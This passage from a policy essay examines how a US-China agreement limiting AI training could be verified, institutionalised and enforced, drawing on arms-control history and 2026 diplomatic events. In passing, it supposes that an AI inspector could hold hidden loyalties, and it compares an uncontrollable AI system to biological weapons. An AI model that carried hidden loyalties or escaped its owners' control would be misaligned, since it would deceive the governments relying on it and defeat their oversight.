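Claims that depend on something outside the computer are another difficulty. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a claim about a new molecule. Checking it independently requires a physical sample, and anyone with a sample can work out the molecule's structure, which is the trade secret. Inspectors might face the same problem if confirming that a model could not help someone make a weapon required a laboratory experiment.

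AI inspectors might eventually help. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system could review sensitive information without revealing it. Engineers could erase the system's memory after each inspection, which they can't do with a person. But both governments would first have to trust the system, and today neither could easily prove to the other that the system had no hidden loyalties.

### How much proof is enough

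Even with a perfect proof, a government must decide how much remaining doubt to accept. American officials in the 1970s considered verification adequate if it could detect, in time to respond, a violation large enough to threaten the country's security. They could still disagree about how large a violation would threaten security and how likely its detection had to be.

Daley draws on the work of Nancy Gallagher, who studied the politics of nuclear verification, to show how people exploit such disagreements. A state can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, though this is difficult and may leave other traces. Opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions that would make muffling easiest and treated any chance of success as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters emphasized the difficulties and the risk of getting caught. The science limited what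 either side could plausibly say, but it did not determine how much risk to take.

Under an agreement on AI training, governments would similarly have to decide how large a secret training run they need to detect, how quickly and with what probability, and how to count a run that a cheater splits among several companies. In Gan's model, deterring breakouts requires a much lower chance of detection than reliably stopping them. Two officials who agree on all the evidence could therefore disagree on whether to sign because only one of them trusts deterrence.

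Daley suggests testing the objections before they become reasons to reject an agreement. The parties would agree in advance on which methods of cheating to try, disclose who paid for the tests, have independent teams repeat them and publish the margins of error. A panel that both governments trusted would handle tests too sensitive to publish, since a cheater could learn from the details what works. Joint trials would give negotiators measured detection rates. In 1962, when Dean asked Kuznetsov for scientific evidence that Soviet seismic stations could identify nuclear tests without inspections, Kuznetsov replied that such evidence was unnecessary and would only prolong the discussion.

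## Agreed rules, international bodies and the response to violations

Evidence that a rival may have cheated is of little use unless both sides have already agreed on what counts as cheating and what happens next. Besides inspectors, an agreement needs a rule precise enough to check, a body that receives the evidence, a procedure for settling disputes over it, and consequences for a violation. Most statements by world leaders do not even include a rule that can be checked. For example, no inspector could test whether humans "remain in control of AI", though one could test whether a site had started a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP without giving 30 days' notice.

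### What states have accepted so far

The newest rule is also the loosest. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the rule as covering only "major" military actions. An AI system that chose targets for a single drone without human involvement would violate the first version but probably not the second.

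In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Even a government that meant to honor it would have to decide whether an officer with ten seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation counts as "involved".

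In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. The 2026 understanding covers much more, but the evidence for it is one official's account in a television interview.

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. They resolved to work together on the problem but took on no obligations. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, which was also nonbinding.

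The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, produced the first legally binding treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and enters into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. A year after opening, it had more than a dozen signatories, including the United States and the EU, but still lacked the required ratifications.

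The treaty also leaves out most of what an agreement between AI rivals would have to cover. It excludes national defense, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly does not apply to research and development before a system is available for use. A company could therefore train a dangerous model without the treaty applying. The parties report to a regular conference on what they have done, but the treaty provides no inspectors to check the reports and no court to hear complaints.

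Britain wants the next set of rules to come from the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, is seeking a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
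- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could become checkable rules, but governments would have to replace "quick" with a deadline, such as the 24 hours that a British bill would give essential services to report serious cyberattacks, and specify which experts may see what. The first and fourth are goals, so no one could say on a particular day that a country had broken them. More precise material may come from UK AISI, which is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. The plan does not yet have a body to judge violations.

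Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The government will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order protects British companies from a one-sided burden, but Britain has little to show other countries when it asks them to accept rules it has not yet adopted itself.

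### Why perfect compliance can mean very little

Governments will probably keep most of these promises, but that alone may not mean that cooperation is succeeding. Because states obey most treaties most of the time, some scholars had concluded that treaties need good management more than punishment. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply because the treaties require so little. They proposed measuring an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves states away from what they would have done without it.

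Suppose a state plans to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. If a treaty sets the limit at 10²⁸, the state can comply without changing its plans. If the limit is 10²⁶, it has to cut the planned compute to a tenth and could gain by cheating, so the second treaty needs inspectors and penalties that the first could do without. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the state's compliance with the first treaty about how it would behave under the second.

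By this measure, the existing commitments on AI are shallow. A 2012 Pentagon directive already called for human judgment over the use of force, so it is hard to name anything the understanding in Shenzhen would require the American armed forces to stop doing. The same test would suit the Manchester Compact. Universal compliance will not be an achievement if no developer has to delay, change or open up anything after the G20 adopts it.

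Shallow agreements can still lead to deeper ones. In 1985, governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that committed them to little beyond research and sharing information. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required them to cut production of the chemicals that destroy ozone. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Because these penalties arrived together with the demanding rules, this history also supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. It gives the AI declarations some value as a first step, provided that governments follow them with deeper agreements.

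### Three ways to organize an agreement

States that want a deeper agreement have to choose an institution to run it. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) argues that states design institutions to solve particular problems. It compares institutions by who belongs (membership), which issues they cover (scope), how many tasks a single body handles (centralization), how members make decisions (control), and how the rules can change (flexibility). These features distinguish three broad proposals for AI.

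| | US-China core agreement | International inspection agency | Overlapping bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Two states, perhaps with chipmaking countries attached | Nearly all states | Different for each body |
| Scope | The largest training runs and data centers | All large AI clusters | One task each: science, testing, incidents, standards |
| Centralization | Low: each side inspects the other | High: a permanent staff inspects and reports | Very low |
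| Control | Both must agree | An elected council votes | Each body has its own rules |
| Flexibility | High: two governments can revise it quickly | Low, unless the treaty lets the council adjust limits | High, but no one coordinates the changes |

Koremenos and colleagues expect states to restrict membership more when members have stronger reasons to cheat. This favors a US-China core, because every extra member is another possible cheater. They cite Downs and Rocke's point that if three states have an agreement and one keeps violating it, the other two have to suspend their own cooperation each time they punish it. But excluded states can undermine the rules. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make the machines, processors and memory that inspectors would need to count, so the United States and China could not keep a complete register of chips on their own.

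People who propose an international AI agency usually model it on either the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to build them, but the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers accept its inspectors only where they choose to. The OPCW applies the same rules to every member, and its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stockpiles. The OPCW is the better model for AI because the most important countries to restrain are the ones leading in AI.

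An agency would also have to change its rules faster than most treaties allow. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on training compute stops protecting anyone within a few years. The Montreal Protocol again offers a solution. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without ratifying a new treaty. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI limits, but they could agree in advance on a formula that lowers the limit every year unless both object.

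Koremenos and colleagues also distinguish flexibility that changes an institution from escape clauses, which let a member depart from a rule temporarily while the rule stays in force. An AI agreement might let a state exceed its limit for a month to repair a dangerous flaw in its computer networks, if it gave notice and admitted extra inspectors. Without such a clause, a state in an emergency would have to either risk its safety or abandon the whole agreement.

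Some of the overlapping bodies already exist, including the UN's scientific panel, the network of testing institutes and the Council of Europe treaty, and a US-China incident channel is planned. If one fails, the others continue, and a country that rejects one can still join another. However, no body has a duty to act on what another finds, and states can take a dispute to whichever body suits them. Koremenos and colleagues describe how the countries that generate most patents moved intellectual property from the UN body responsible for it to the World Trade Organization (WTO), because the WTO had better means of enforcement. With AI, a powerful state might instead choose the body least able to enforce its rules.

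Two detailed proposals mix these designs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of 2025 starts from a coalition led by the United States and China, invites all states to join, and creates a central technical body. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that would lead toward superintelligence. AI Futures Project's Plan A of 2026 is closer to a pure core agreement between the United States and China. The draft treaty requires much deeper cooperation than anything states have accepted, and by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument it needs correspondingly strong enforcement. The institute acknowledges that the political will for the treaty does not exist yet.

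A core agreement on limits, with independent experts to establish the facts, seems the most workable combination. The most demanding commitments would apply to the smallest group of members, which is easier to monitor. The looser bodies could continue to handle the science, testing and incident reports, where governments have less reason to cheat.

### The precedent for keeping technology in few hands

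A different approach may have stronger historical precedent, in which the leading powers keep advanced AI from spreading but do not limit their own development. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) examined how states have governed powerful technologies with military uses. They found only one multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent, which they call NPT+. It has three components: a club of states that keeps the technology from outsiders, norms for how members use it, and economic benefits for states that go without it.

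NPT+ is easier to agree on because it protects the lead of the states that have to enforce it. Its monitoring can also be less intrusive, since watching goods cross borders reveals fewer secrets than watching what happens inside a country. Cheating by an outsider is also less alarming, because a tenth nuclear-armed country would upset the balance of power much less than the first did.

Even so, Emery-Xu and colleagues see three obstacles. Outsiders resent the restrictions, and firms inside the club want to sell to those outsiders. Powerful members overlook violations by their friends. AI is probably harder to monitor than nuclear technology, except perhaps for the chips. Chinese policy adds a more basic problem, because a club cannot keep a technology from spreading while one of its two main members gives it away. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*,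 describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. The members could still agree to stop publishing model weights above some level of capability.

The other approach, verified limits on the leading powers themselves, has a poor record. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the middle of the nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The apparent exceptions have other explanations:

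- States gave up biological weapons because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, and the Soviet Union violated the ban anyway.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where few strategists thought they would be useful.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once they began to look practical.

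This is a serious argument against a US-China agreement on limits, but it depends heavily on the condition about substitutes. That condition excludes the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles under inspection, because both sides could deliver warheads by other means. Once we exclude such cases, few technologies remain, so the lack of a precedent among them is weak evidence that an agreement is impossible.

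Part of the argument supports the opposite conclusion. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, biological weapons were also unattractive because they could harm the side that used them. An AI system that its owner cannot control has the same defect. If leaders came to see superintelligence this way, banning it would be more like banning biological weapons than banning something they wanted.

NPT+ also does not limit the race among states inside the club. Emery-Xu and colleagues say NPT+ would be enough if AI became safer as it advanced, much as additional warheads lost their value once each superpower could survive a first strike and retaliate. If developers instead accept new risks with each advance, NPT+ would reduce the number of states taking those risks, but eventually one of them would be unlucky. They conclude that it is too early to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or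 a single international monopoly on advanced AI is the most feasible. A register of AI chips would be useful for any of the three, so states need not choose between them at the start.

### From suspicion to judgment

Suppose states A and B have agreed to limit training runs. The register shows that B cannot account for 100,000 chips, and A's satellites have found an unlisted building with large chillers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-developed procedure for such a case, and an AI agreement could adopt a similar one.

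1. **Inquiry.** A asks B to explain. Under the chemical convention, B has ten days to answer. B might produce a sales contract that accounts for the chips and show that the building is a refrigerated warehouse.
2. **Challenge inspection.** If the answer does not satisfy A, it can demand an inspection of the building. B has no right to refuse. The convention's council can stop a frivolous request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.
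3. **Access.** B gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and has up to 108 hours after that to let them into the site. They may stay for 84 hours.
4. **Judgment.** The inspectors send a final report within 30 days. The council then decides whether B has violated the treaty, and whether A abused its right to ask.

Under these limits, the process takes about seven weeks from A's first question to the final report. In Gan's model of a pause, A has 12 months to respond to a breakout that begins at the start of the agreement, and 8.6 months if it begins a year later. A seven-week process therefore leaves A enough time to respond if inspectors notice the signs early.

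Some of the chemical convention's inspection rules would have to change for data centers. The convention lets the host protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. This is reasonable at a chemical plant, but at a data center it would hide what inspectors came to see. The 108-hour delay would also give a cheater time to stop a banned training run and erase the evidence. If the site had already filed hashes of its records, it could still destroy the records but could not replace them with false ones, and missing records would count against it. An undeclared site would have filed no hashes, so inspectors would need to get there much sooner.

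The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no state has demanded one since it took effect in 1997. A demand is a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. New START avoided this problem by allowing the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year, with no accusation required. An AI agreement could likewise allow each state a set number of short-notice visits a year, so that inspecting a warehouse in another country would be routine.

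International bodies have been slower to rule on violations than to carry out inspections. The Syrian air force dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Investigators from the chemical weapons inspectorate named the air force as responsible in April 2020, and member states suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. Meanwhile, Russia, Syria's ally, had used its veto in the UN Security Council to block the renewal of a separate investigation. A breakout in AI would be over long before such a process ended.

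A dispute between the two leading powers would be harder still to resolve, because each has a veto in the Security Council. They could instead set up a joint commission, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 for their arms treaties. In 1983, American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union insisted it was for tracking objects in space. That commission could not settle the dispute, because neither side could outvote the other, and Soviet leaders admitted the violation only in 1989.

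The parties could avoid such a deadlock by separating the facts from the response. A panel of experts, chosen in advance and including some from countries that both sides trust, would report whether the building contained AI chips and what the chips had run, but A would decide how to respond. Governments are more likely to accept an outside panel's findings if they can still choose their own response, and B would find it harder to dismiss those findings than an accusation from A's intelligence services.

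### What a violator would face

Most international organizations leave punishment to their members. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of the WTO, where a panel decides whether a country has broken the trade rules and the injured country then retaliates within set limits. These limits help prevent excessive punishment and cycles of retaliation.

An AI agreement would need responses to violations that vary in strength. If the only penalty were ending the agreement, A would ignore small violations, and B could keep committing them. One possible scale follows.

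| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A late or incomplete report | B corrects it and accepts extra inspections |
| More unexplained computing than the agreement allows | B switches off the chips in question until it has explained the gap |
| A completed training run above the limit | B loses computing time and shared benefits, and hands over records of the run |
| A breakout in progress | A resumes its own development, and other members cut off chips and trade |

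Retaliating in kind is a poor response to the smaller violations, because it adds a second dangerous training run to the first. Making the violator switch off chips reduces the danger. A secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2.8 million H100-hours. If the penalty were three times that amount, the violator would have to shut down a site with 10,000 H100s for 35 days. It would accept this only if it wanted to keep the agreement, so the penalty is better suited to a government whose company broke the rules than to one that has decided to break out of the agreement.

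Violations in AI are also hard to undo. The United States could watch by satellite as the Soviet Union tore down the Krasnoyarsk radar, but if B deleted an illegal model in front of inspectors, it could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. The response therefore has to offset any advantage B may still have, for instance by lowering B's later limits.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty goes much further. If milder measures fail, its members could sabotage a forbidden project or destroy its hardware by force, even in a country that never joined. The treaty allows this on the premise that such a project could kill everyone. But a state that did not share the premise would see the attack as an act of war, and if that state had nuclear weapons, the attack could itself cause a catastrophe. The United States or China would find A's threat to resume development more believable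 than a threat of bombing.

### When the alarm is false

Gan's model has no false alarms, but a real agreement would produce them, and most alarms might be false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that B is cheating in a given year. If B is cheating, monitoring raises an alarm 32% of the time, the rate that was enough to deter cheating in Gan's model. If B is honest, a faulty meter or a lost shipment raises an alarm 5% of the time. Suppose also that a challenge inspection would find evidence of cheating 80% of the time if B were cheating, and would wrongly seem to find it 5% of the time if B were honest.

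| What A knows | Chance that B is cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| Monitoring has raised an alarm | 25% |
| An inspection then finds evidence | 84% |
| An inspection then finds nothing | 7% |

If A resumed development at the first alarm, it would be wrong three times out of four. With the same error rate on both sides, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm during the five-year pause in Plan A even if both countries comply throughout, so an agreement that ended at the first alarm would be fragile.

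A false alarm can also cause the race that the agreement exists to prevent:

1. A faulty sensor suggests that B is secretly training a model.
2. A worries that it has little time and quietly restarts its own program.
3. B's inspectors detect the restart. This alarm is correct. B knows that it was complying, so A's accusation looks like an excuse.
4. B restarts too, and A takes this as proof that it was right about B all along.

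Neither government has lied, and both were responding to evidence. If A had attacked B's data center at step 2, the mistake could have started a war.

The United States and China have had a false alarm of this kind, though over chemicals. In July 1993, American officials accused the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, which China denied. Ports would not receive the ship, so it waited at sea for weeks. Inspectors advised by American experts finally searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologize, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence. The inspection settled the facts, but the incident left China with a lasting grievance and a reason to distrust the next American accusation.

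Agreed steps would reduce this danger. The first inquiry should be private, so that neither leader has to back down in public. A should be free to prepare to restart, for example by bringing staff and equipment together, as long as it tells B and does not begin training. Preparing shortens the time A would lose if the alarm proved correct, and telling B keeps it from mistaking the preparations for a breakout. If the inspection finds nothing, A should say so publicly and pay B's costs.

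These steps work less well as the response window shrinks. A government with a year to respond can easily spend seven weeks on an inquiry, but one with three months might not risk it. An agreement can survive more false alarms if breakout would take longer, which is another reason to limit the number of chips as well as their use.

### Objections to a common authority

The most familiar objection is that no state should let foreigners decide what happens on its territory. The United States acted on it after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but in 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse one on grounds of national security. Koremenos and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that states do give up authority when they gain enough in return, as European countries did when they abolished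 their national currencies. That is right about trade and money, but no major power has given up comparable control over its defense. The two governments are more likely to accept an AI agreement that requires them to admit inspectors to particular sites than one that requires them to obey a council on AI in general.

Other countries might object that such an agreement would make the dominance of the United States and China permanent. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that a divided international system is probably unavoidable if only some nations are allowed to have transformative AI. They suggest guaranteeing the others access to its benefits through online services. The nuclear case shows why this may not satisfy them. The NPT commits its nuclear members to work toward disarmament, but more than half a century after it took effect, all five still have their weapons. The other countries could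 ask for seats on the expert panel and for an expiry date on the agreement, so that the two powers would have to bargain with them again. Many of them would still be safer under an unequal agreement than during an unrestrained race.

Governments could also abuse verification powers. One state could demand inspections to disrupt another's companies or to learn about its defenses, as American intelligence did through the UN teams in Iraq. A government could also use rules against dangerous AI research to watch or silence scientists at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses part of this problem by letting its executive council review whether a request was abusive and make the accuser pay. Limiting the number of visits per year and what inspectors may record would also help. Abuse at home is harder for an international body to prevent, which is a good reason to base the agreement on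 large data centers, which few people own, and to be much more cautious about policing research.

The last objection is that the United States does not want these arrangements. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). American resistance can also disable an existing central body. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals court, which has had too few to hear a case since December 2019.

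Yet the same administration has accepted commitments to a single rival. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel among them, and Roytburg reports that the two countries were discussing guardrails while Trump publicly rejected them. President Reagan, who did not favor world government, signed the treaty that let Soviet inspectors into the United States. A US-China agreement with inspectors from both sides and no authority above either government would avoid most of what American officials say they oppose.

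It would not remove every American objection, because some apply to any limit. In the interview about human control of military AI, Bessent also said that keeping American companies' technological lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. A government that relies on its lead for protection may agree to warnings and to human control of weapons, because these do not reduce that lead. But it will not accept a limit on training until it fears its own most advanced systems at least as much as China's.
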